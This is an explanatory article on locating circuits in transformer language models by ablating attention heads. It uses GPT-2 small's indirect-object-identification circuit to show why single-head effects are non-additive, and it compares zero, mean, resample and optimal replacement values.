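# Locating the parts of a circuit by ablating attention heads, and why the effects need not add up

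## Attention heads, circuits and the name-completion task

Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a neural network carry out a given behaviour. They replace the output of one part with a neutral value, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how much worse the network does at the task. In language models, the part is often an attention head, a small unit that moves information from one position in a text to another. Much of this research is on GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019.

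The effect of removing an attention head is easy to measure but harder to interpret. Removing either of two heads alone might reduce a model's performance by a third, yet removing both might reduce it by only slightly more than a third, or eliminate it entirely. The combined effect depends on how heads pass results to one another, and therefore on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

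### The residual stream and what a head does to it

A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of GPT-2 small holds twelve attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every position separately. No head or MLP overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes an output and adds it on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and after the last layer it is simply a sum:

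final vector = embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, which is conventionally called "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever one component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it.

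An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position where it will write, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention, and the head "attends to" an earlier token if the weight on that token is high. The head then averages the value vectors using the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies information from, while the values determine what it copies from them.

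Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot affect one another. A head in an earlier layer can affect a later one through the later head's query, keys or values. A change to the query or keys changes where the later head attends, while a change to the values alone changes what it copies from there. The usual shorthand gives the layer and then the head, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9.

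### From a sum of outputs to a prediction

To predict the next token, the model normalises the final vector at the last position by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by a measure of their spread, and applying a learned rescaling. A last matrix converts the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Apart from the division, this stretch is linear, so as long as the divisor stays fixed, the logit of any token is a sum with one term for each component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a 7-billion-parameter model with a slightly simpler normalisation. This makes it natural to expect ablation effects to add. If one head contributes 1.0 to a score and another contributes 0.5, removing both should lower the score by 1.5.

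The arithmetic holds only if the divisor stays the same and no later component changes its output. In general, neither is true. Removing a head's output from the stream changes the size of the final vector, and therefore the divisor. It also changes the input to every downstream component, so a later head computes different queries, keys and values, and its own term in the sum changes.

Researchers distinguish a head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. *Successor Heads*, a study of heads that continue series such as days and numbers, illustrates this with a diagram of a head A, a later component D, and the output O. One arrow runs straight from A to O, another from A to D, and a third from D to O.

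*Successor Heads* (2023) measures the direct effect of A by running the whole model intact and then, at the end, replacing A's output in the residual stream with the ablated value. D has already processed the original input, so the change reflects only A's direct path to the output. The indirect effect is measured by ablating A from the start, so that D receives altered input, and restoring A's original output at the end. Ablating A without restoring anything gives the total effect, which is what an ordinary ablation measures.

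For example, suppose A adds 2 to a score, and D adds 1 when A is intact but only 0.4 when A is ablated. With the divisor fixed, the direct effect of ablating A is a loss of 2, the indirect effect is a loss of 0.6, and the total effect is a loss of 2.6. If D's contribution had instead risen after the ablation, the indirect effect would have been a gain, and the total loss would have been less than 2.

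The model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token, so a head that writes at an earlier token has no direct effect on that prediction. It can affect the prediction only through later heads that carry its information to the last token.

### Circuits

A circuit is the subset of a model's components, together with their connections, that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph and a circuit as a subgraph. The nodes are components such as heads, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. To run a circuit by itself, they ablate every node outside it, replacing each node's output with an average, and look at the resulting logits.

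Whole heads are fairly coarse nodes for a circuit, because a head may do several jobs at once and ablating it can disrupt all of them. Other researchers have instead defined circuits over features, which are interpretable directions in a model's internal vectors.

### The name-completion task

Wang and colleagues set out to explain a behaviour called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Choosing the name that has appeared only once is enough to get the right answer.

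Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in both orders, and drew the names from a list of 100 first names. Every name was a single token, so that positions lined up between sentences. The discussion below mostly concerns four positions. IO is "Mary", S1 is the first "John", S2 is the second "John", and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

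The main measure of performance is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive value means the model assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for the right name was only 49%, because it also assigns probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

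The logit difference between Mary and John does not depend on the logits of other tokens. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so the measure separates the model's choice between the names from its expectation that some name comes next. A head that only helped the model to expect a name would therefore not change the logit difference.

### How the heads find the right name

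Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They left the MLPs running and did not try to explain them. Five of the classes carry out the rule, in layer order.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 ("went") | S1 | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | marks "John" as repeated |
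| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 | marks "John" as repeated, by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | carries the mark to the last position |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copies "Mary" to the output |

The circuit first marks the repeated name, by two routes. In one, Duplicate Token heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first. The other has two stages. A Previous Token head at "went" attends one token back and stores at its own position the information that the preceding token was "John". In a later layer, an Induction head at the second "John" computes a query that matches this information, and so attends to "went". The Induction head depends on the Previous Token head for its key, because without the information stored at "went" the query has nothing to match.

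Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in small two-layer models, where these heads continue repeated sequences. When a token comes up again, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and copies that token. In the name task, the heads' output serves instead as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this output.

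Both routes leave their results in the residual stream at the second "John" (S2), but the model makes its prediction at "to" (END). S-Inhibition heads at END attend to S2 with an average weight of 0.51 and copy information from there into the stream at END. This information enters the queries of the Name Mover heads and turns their attention away from "John".

The S-Inhibition heads copy two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for that name's position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Inverting the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, inverting the name signal alone lowered it to 1.77, and inverting both lowered it to −3.16. The logit difference is approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where a signal counts as 1 when original, −1 when inverted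 and, for the name signal, 0 when random. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. So two influences on the same later heads can be nearly additive, at least when the experimenter alters the signals and leaves the heads in place.

The position signal comes from the earlier Duplicate Token and Induction heads. When Wang and colleagues altered this signal in those heads' outputs, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered it in the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

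In the last step, the Name Mover heads attend to the names earlier in the sentence. Because their queries now steer them away from "John", most of that attention goes to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. They then copy the name they attend to, which raises its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many different names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Name Movers write at END, so they have a large direct effect on the prediction, while Duplicate Token and Induction heads write at S2 and affect it only indirectly.

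Two Negative Name Mover heads and eight Backup Name Mover heads make up the rest of the 26.

If the model works by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that mentioned the subject again instead did not hurt performance, with a logit difference of 3.64 and an error rate of 0.4%.

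### Why researchers still use this circuit

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and was already much smaller than the largest models when Wang and colleagues studied it, but its name-completion circuit is still the usual test case in 2026. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who present *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, call the name-completion task (IOI) the most-replicated task in the field. They use it to check that an algorithm finds the right heads and not just any set of heads with a high score.

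Wang and colleagues worked out the parts of the name-completion circuit by hand. They started at the logits and traced back, asking at each stage which heads fed the ones they had already found. They examined where each head attended and tested what it did. They also ablated groups of heads together, which exposed the backup heads. For many pairs of heads, this work gives separate evidence on whether one feeds the other or both do the same job, so a researcher can check the results of ablating the pair against that evidence.

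The model is also small enough to test every pair of its 144 heads, 10,296 in all. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, replacing the heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on a sentence with a different answer. In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair was enough to switch the model to the new answer more than 90% of the time. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, exactly one pair was enough. All six models solve the task with about 99% accuracy, so the list of heads in the table describes one trained network, not the architecture.

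The IOI circuit is well known, so an AI agent that "rediscovers" it may be recalling it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit without letting it run any experiments, and it listed heads and their roles from memory.

The circuit also reproduces GPT-2 small's correct answers better than its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ablated every head outside the circuit to its average. The remaining 26 heads kept about 96% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the model with all its heads ablated this way. They made the same choice as the full model on 99.5% of the sentences it gets right, but on only 15% of those it gets wrong.

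## Removing one head at a time

In the simplest ablation experiment, researchers remove one attention head, measure how much worse the model performs, and put the head back before removing the next. This gives one number per head, and they often use the ranking as a first list of candidates for the circuit.

### The procedure

The researcher chooses a set of prompts and a score, such as the name-completion sentences and the logit difference, and runs the intact model to get its average score. The model then runs again on the same prompts. This time, when the run reaches the layer of the chosen head h, a replacement value enters the residual stream instead of the head's output, either at every token position or only at selected ones. Every later component then computes its output afresh from the altered stream. The drop for the head is

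D(h) = average score of the intact model − average score with h ablated

A positive drop means that the head was helping. A negative drop means that the model scored better without it.

A gate variable makes the definition exact. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's term in its layer's sum by a number ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. With a second term for the replacement value, the combined output of the heads in one layer is

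sum over heads h of [ ξ(h) × output(h) + (1 − ξ(h)) × replacement(h) ]

Michel and colleagues replaced the head's output with zero, so their formula has only the first term. A researcher can ablate a head at only some positions by giving it a separate gate at each position.

The intact run sets every gate to 1, and a single-head ablation changes exactly one of them to 0. GPT-2 small has 144 gates, so there are 2^144 possible settings, about 2 × 10^43. The single-head experiment covers 145 of these, including the intact run, and measures every drop relative to that run.

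Removing one head at a time takes one extra forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) per head for each prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a set of 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 extra passes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) estimates how the computation grows with model size. The computation for each pass is proportional to the number of parameters, and the number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much computation. The paper reports more than 50,000 head ablations on small models at many stages of training, each on 10,000 samples of text, but none on its larger models, which have up to 13 billion parameters.

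### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They described two ways to remove a head, which both replace its output with zeros but treat the attention of later heads differently.

The procedure above, called full ablation, removes every path from the head to the output: the direct path, the paths through the values, queries and keys of later heads, and the paths through later MLPs.

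Pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. In the first, the researcher runs the intact model and records every head's attention weights. In the second, the researcher sets the chosen head's output to zero and forces all the heads to use the recorded weights. Later heads therefore attend to the same tokens as before, although what they copy from those tokens may change. This removes the head's direct path and its paths through later heads' values, but keeps its influence on later attention.

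In a model without MLPs, fixing the attention weights makes every head a linear function of the residual stream. A pattern-preserving ablation then subtracts from the logits exactly the terms that involve the ablated head, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered this ablation a principled way to measure a head's contribution in such models. MLPs are nonlinear, so the subtraction is not exact in models that have them.

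The choice between full and pattern-preserving ablation matters most for heads that mainly affect where other heads attend. On the name task, fully ablating an S-Inhibition head lets the Name Movers' attention shift back towards "John". A pattern-preserving ablation would keep their attention on "Mary", so most of the drop should disappear. The same applies to the Previous Token heads, which act through the Induction heads' keys. Using only pattern-preserving ablation could therefore cause a researcher to miss the first half of the induction mechanism.

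### Early studies of head removal

Michel and colleagues tested a transformer that translates English into French. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads, 16 in each of six layers. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed alone, and removing four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. They also tested BERT, a language model with 144 heads, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. There too, they could remove most heads individually with little effect.

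Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". Their figures show that this redundancy depends on the rest of the model being intact. The 96 changes they list for removing single encoder heads add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, so if the effects were additive, removing all the encoder's heads would improve the translations. But when they removed 80% of these heads together, the BLEU score fell to around 30.

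They also removed heads from all parts of each model in increasing order of estimated importance. They could remove up to 20% of the translation model's heads and up to 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, but beyond that it fell sharply. To estimate importance, they used the gradient of the model's loss (its prediction error) with respect to each gate, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the gate. This ordering worked better than ordering the heads by how much performance dropped when each was removed alone.

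Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also put a gate on each head, but used training to choose which gates to close. They started from a trained English–Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads, added a penalty for every gate likely to stay open, and continued training the encoder and the gates while holding the rest of the model fixed. On the WMT translation data, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film and television subtitles, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

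The last heads to be removed were those with a recognisable job, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. Voita and colleagues concluded that a small number of specialised heads matter for translation and that the model can do without most of the others. Their result does not measure D(h), because the remaining heads adapted as training continued. As the number of heads shrank, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to follow grammatical relations. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the model needs for the task after retraining, which may be far fewer than the original model was using.

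Researchers still use Michel and colleagues' method of setting outputs to zero. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, applied it to two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked heads and MLPs by how well each one's direct contribution to the output answered multiple-choice questions about medical terms, then removed them cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked. Accuracy fell from about 75% to the chance level of 20% by the time they had removed 20 components. It fell more slowly when they removed components at random.

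### Single-head drops on the name task

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the drop in logit difference from removing each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 name-completion sentences. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence that had the same template but three different names, so that no name was repeated. The table gives the average drop for the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.06 either side of these averages.

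| Class | Drop when each head alone is ablated |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | 4.11: +0.45; 2.2: +0.06 |
| Duplicate Token | 3.0: +0.54; 0.1: +0.18; 0.10: +0.17 |
| Induction | 5.5: +1.08; 6.9: +0.44; 5.9: +0.38; 5.8: +0.11 |
| S-Inhibition | 8.6: +1.21; 7.9: +0.99; 8.10: +0.96; 7.3: +0.51 |
| Name Mover | 10.0: +0.38; 9.9: +0.29; 9.6: −0.47 |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.7: +0.34; 10.6: +0.18; 10.10: +0.11; 10.1: +0.11; 10.2: +0.05; 11.9: +0.05; 9.0: −0.02; 11.2: −0.36 |
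| Negative Name Mover | 11.10: −0.83; 10.7: −1.25 |

The nine largest drops all come from heads that detect the repeated name or carry that information to the last position. Head 10.0, the highest-ranked head that writes the answer, is tenth.

Induction head 5.5 ranks second, with a drop of 1.08, although it has no direct effect on the prediction. Without it, the S-Inhibition heads pass on less evidence of the repeat, and the Name Movers are steered less strongly away from "John". The S-Inhibition heads have large positive drops for the same reason. They receive information from several earlier heads, and all three Name Movers depend on them.

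Removing either Negative Name Mover, 10.7 or 11.10, raises the logit difference because these heads lower the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. The rise is 1.25 for 10.7, the largest from removing any single head in the model, and 0.83 for 11.10.

The small effect of removing Name Mover 9.9 is harder to explain. The head attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output, yet removing it lowers the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by only 0.29. In a reverse experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the model on a version of the sentence with three different names and inserted only 9.9's output from the original sentence. This raised the same logit difference by 2.58, more than inserting any other head's output did, which rules out the possibility that 9.9 simply contributes little.

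The ordinary drop is much smaller because it is a total effect, which includes downstream changes that offset most of the direct loss. The ablation doesn't change the outputs of the other heads in layer 9, so the compensation must come from that layer's MLP, from layers 10 and 11, or from the final normalisation, which may divide by a smaller number after a large vector is removed.

For Name Mover 9.6, the compensation is larger than the loss. Inserting its output alone into the other sentence raised the logit difference by 1.09, the second-largest increase, but removing it from the intact model also improved performance, by 0.47. It ranks 142nd out of 144 heads by the drop in performance when each head is removed alone, even though it copies the right answer.

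Removing backup head 10.2 while the Name Movers are working causes a drop of just 0.05, which ranks it 29th. Once all three Name Movers are ablated, removing 10.2 as well causes a further drop of 0.31.

### Interpreting a large drop

A large drop shows that the head matters for this score on these prompts when the rest of the model is intact. The drop also depends on the replacement value. When the replacement came from a sentence with the two names swapped, which still contains a repeated name, all four Induction heads, including head 5.5, fell out of the top 26.

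Whether the rest of the model is intact can even change the sign of a head's effect. Ablating head 10.7 in the intact model improves the logit difference by 1.25, but ablating it when the three Name Movers are already ablated worsens the logit difference by 0.27. These are the head's effects in two different models, so neither number is its "real" importance.

The measured effect of removing a head can depend just as much on the score used. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of this difference, but removing most other heads increased it, even though the model as a whole did not improve. They attribute the increase to the damaged model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for in-context learning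 to get right.

The effects of removing a head carry over to other data to some extent. Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on a second dataset for each model and found that the heads' effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects on one dataset also tended to have large effects on the other.

A large drop does not show that the head computes the answer or stores the information behind it. Removing head 8.6 causes the largest drop, but this head does not supply the name "Mary". When Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted only its output into the sentence with three different names, the logit difference barely changed (−0.02). That sentence contained no "Mary" for the Name Movers to copy, so directing their attention better could not help.

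In principle, removing a head could cause a drop in performance even if the head carries no information about the task. Olsson and colleagues point out that the removal may make the input to a later MLP unusual enough that some of its neurons stop working properly. To connect a drop to a particular job, researchers need further evidence, such as where the head attends, what it writes and which later heads use its output.

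### Interpreting a small drop

A head can matter to a task even if removing it has little or no effect. In the name task, head 9.9 contributes strongly to the answer, but removing it has only a small effect because later components compensate. Head 10.2 contributes little until other heads fail. Ablating a single head cannot distinguish these cases from each other, or from a head that plays no part in the task.

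In their review of work on attention heads, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the difficulty to the assumption of independence, under which removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. They note that this assumption often fails in neural networks. Olsson and colleagues give an example in which no later head needs to change its behaviour. If two heads write similar outputs and one is removed, the final normalisation can scale up what remains and hide part of the effect.

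An average near zero can also hide large effects on individual prompts. The confidence interval that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for head 10.2 implies a standard deviation of about 0.39 across sentences, several times the average drop of 0.05. Removing the head therefore changes the result noticeably on many sentences, probably helping on some and hurting on others. For their gradient-based estimate, Michel and colleagues took absolute values before averaging so that positive and negative effects would not cancel.

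Finally, a head may do something that the experiment does not measure. An experiment that uses name-completion sentences, for example, barely tests a head that processes dates or punctuation.

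## What to put in the head's place: zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

The drop in performance measured for a head depends on the value that replaces its output. The usual choices are zero, the head's average output, and its output on another prompt. A newer method searches for the constant that reduces performance the least.

### The mean and the deviation

A head's output on a prompt x can be split into two parts:

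output(x) = mean + deviation(x)

A head's output on a prompt can be split into a mean and a deviation. The mean is the head's average output over a set of prompts, the reference distribution, and the deviation is its output on that prompt minus the mean. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use this split to explain why different ablations can give different results. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps the mean and removes the deviation. Resample ablation keeps the mean but replaces the deviation with one from another prompt.

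Suppose a head writes two numbers, c and s, at the last position of a name-completion prompt. c is always 4, while s is +1 if the right name is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John". Each name is right on half of the prompts, so the head's mean output is (4, 0), and its deviation from the mean is (0, +1) or (0, −1).

The signal s always points to the right name and adds 1 to the logit difference. A later component also favours the right name, using evidence from other heads, and adds max(0, c − 2), which is 2 when c is 4. The intact logit difference is 1 + 2 = 3.

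| Replacement | Contribution of s | Contribution of the later component | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Zero: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean: (4, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resample: (4, +1) or (4, −1) at random | 1 or −1 | 2 | 3 or 1, average 2 | 0 or 2, average 1 |

The head's information about the answer adds 1 to the logit difference, but zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 3. The other 2 are lost because zero ablation also removes c, which the later component relied on as a constant bias. Mean and resample ablation preserve that bias. They give the same average drop here only because the logit difference depends linearly on s.

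### Zero ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference data, and it removes everything the head contributes, including any part that never varies. But Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a bias, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that zero ablation measures the loss of information more accurately in networks trained with dropout. Dropout sets random components to zero during training, so later components learn to treat a zero as missing information. But dropout also tends to spread the same function across many components, which makes a behaviour harder to locate.

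Zero ablation is also easy to implement wrongly. Each head in a layer first computes its own short vector, and an output matrix then mixes the vectors from all the heads. Zeroing a head's vector before the mixing removes only that head, whereas zeroing the same channels afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two methods on a copying task. Their estimates of individual heads' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

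### Mean ablation and the reference distribution

Mean ablation removes information that varies across the prompts used to compute the mean and keeps information that is constant across them. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes.

Every sentence in the name task contains a repeated name. If Wang and colleagues had averaged a Duplicate Token head's output over these sentences, the average would still have carried the signal that a name was repeated. Later heads could have used that signal, and the Duplicate Token head would have looked less important than it is.

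They averaged instead over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so the average does not contain the signal. The sentences still have the same grammar and need a name at the end, so the average keeps that information.

Wang and colleagues also computed a separate average for each token position in each template. The tenth token might be a verb in one template and a name in another, so replacing a head's output with an average across templates would remove grammatical information unrelated to the choice between the names.

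The same issue explains why the induction heads fell in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ranking when the replacement sentence also repeated a name. The repeated name restored part of the signal that the ablation was meant to remove.

Replacing a head's output with its average over a broader reference distribution removes more information. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces heads' outputs with their averages over natural text, at every position. This average keeps a head's usual level of output but little that is specific to any one task.

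One of the three main objections to mean ablation is that the average may be a value the head never produces. In the example above, s is always +1 or −1, but its mean is 0. Similarly, averaging the output of a head that copies names gives a blend of many names. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the model's output depends linearly on the head and the error is squared distance. But most of a transformer's later computation is nonlinear, so the mean can be a poor substitute.

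Mean ablation also misses any contribution that is the same on every input. If the head in the example wrote only c, mean ablation would give a drop of 0, even though the later component could not work without c. This is a fault only if the researcher wants to count that constant as part of the behaviour.

The third objection is that averaging by position requires prompts that line up. Li and Janson had this problem with the name task, where prompts vary in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the "mean" there is just the head's output on that prompt and still carries its content. They avoided this by pooling the later positions. Open-ended text is harder to handle because the same position can hold almost anything.

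### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one it actually produces on another prompt. That prompt can be a random one from the same task or a matched version of the original. Li and Janson call the matched kind counterfactual ablation. On the name task, the matched prompt has the same template but different names.

The main objection is that the replacement can add false information as well as remove true information. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of 0.5. Replacing the component's output with its output on the other input makes the classifier give the wrong label a probability of 1.

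Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared mean and resample ablation in the language model Pythia-2.8B, on a task that asks which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model by either method removed all information about the right athlete, but the accuracies differed. Mean ablation left about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation left 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and the model gave that athlete's sport instead.

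The damage from resampling also depends on how closely the replacement prompt matches the original. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a task with one sentence template, where the prompts differed only in a noun and the years. It did much more damage on the name task, where a random replacement often came from a different template and could conflict with the original at almost every position.

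Matched prompts reduce these conflicts, but researchers have to design them for each task, and some comparisons do not allow a good match. For instance, adding "not" to "Paris is a city" shifts every later word by one position. A matched prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement may still carry useful information about the original prompt.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a specific question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component's information about the input? To answer it, they replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's:

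a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(model with the component set to a, intact model)

The average is over the task's prompts. In Li and Janson's main experiments, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two models make identical predictions. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

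Optimal ablation gives a lower bound on the damage from any replacement that does not depend on the current input. By definition, no constant gives a lower average loss than the optimal constant a*. A random replacement, such as one resampled from unrelated prompts, has an expected loss that is an average of the losses from many fixed values, so it cannot be lower either. The bound does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the original prompt.

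Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of useful information about the input, and spoofing, the harm from a replacement that resembles another input or conflicts with the rest of the model's activations. Zero, mean, random resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

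The table is based on the loss from ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs on the name task. Its last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the components and the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Method | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
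| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean, over the task's prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean, over sentences with unrelated names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, mean ablation produced about three times the loss of optimal ablation, and zero ablation about nine times. The older methods' average losses were much closer to one another, and the average for zero ablation was only about 1.4 times that for mean ablation. Their rankings of the components differed more, with zero ablation agreeing least with the counterfactual ranking.

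Li and Janson also searched for small sets of connections that could do the name task while every other connection was ablated. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resample ablation.

Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit also looked better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss, whereas under the other methods the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson suggest that the hand-built circuit did worse under the older methods because of spoofing by the components outside it.

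In a third experiment, they hid the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored the original outputs of a few layers and measured how much of the lost probability for the right answer came back. Earlier work had hidden the subject with random noise. In GPT-2-XL, restoring the best window of five attention layers recovered 20.2% with noise and 42.6% with an optimal constant. In a group of layers that seemed unimportant, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The optimal constant therefore showed more clearly which layers mattered.

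The weakness of optimal ablation is that the constant may do more than replace missing information. In the example with c and s, the best constant is (5, 0). It removes the signal s but raises the later component's contribution from 2 to 3, which restores the logit difference exactly. The measured loss is zero, although the head normally contributes 1 through s. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may also activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, though they think large unused mechanisms are unlikely.

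A large loss under optimal ablation is therefore strong evidence that the model needs the head's information, because no constant could replace that information. A small loss is weaker evidence that the intact model does not use the head. The optimal constant also depends on the choice of prompts. If every prompt contains a repeated name, the constant can include the signal that a name is repeated, just as an average over those prompts would.

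### How much the choice changes the result

Replacing a head's output with zero or with its mean sometimes gives similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were set to zero and by 36.3% when they were set to their mean, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Zeroing five random heads caused a drop of about 6%.

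In other cases, the choice of replacement value determines whether there is an effect at all. In a small test posted online in 2026, an independent researcher looked for the head behind one feature in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The feature responds to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but mean-ablating the same head increased it by 7%.

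The researcher attributed the difference to zero being an unfamiliar value for the model. The reference distribution may also have contributed, because the mean came from the test sequences themselves, which all ended with a repeated token. If head 3 signals repetition, mean ablation could have preserved much of that signal. The test covered only one layer of one model and did not distinguish between these explanations.

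Park and colleagues had a different problem with mean ablation. They studied models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and asked whether heads that became active after this training mattered more than heads found only in the original model's circuit. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating five heads from either group reduced the score on a mathematics competition benchmark from about 60 to about 50, so the pilot did not show which group mattered more.

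After a pilot, the researchers concluded that mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups, and they used zero ablation for their main experiments. Their prompts varied in length, content and stage of reasoning, which made it hard to construct a suitable average. But the pilot result may also have been small because the two groups mattered equally.

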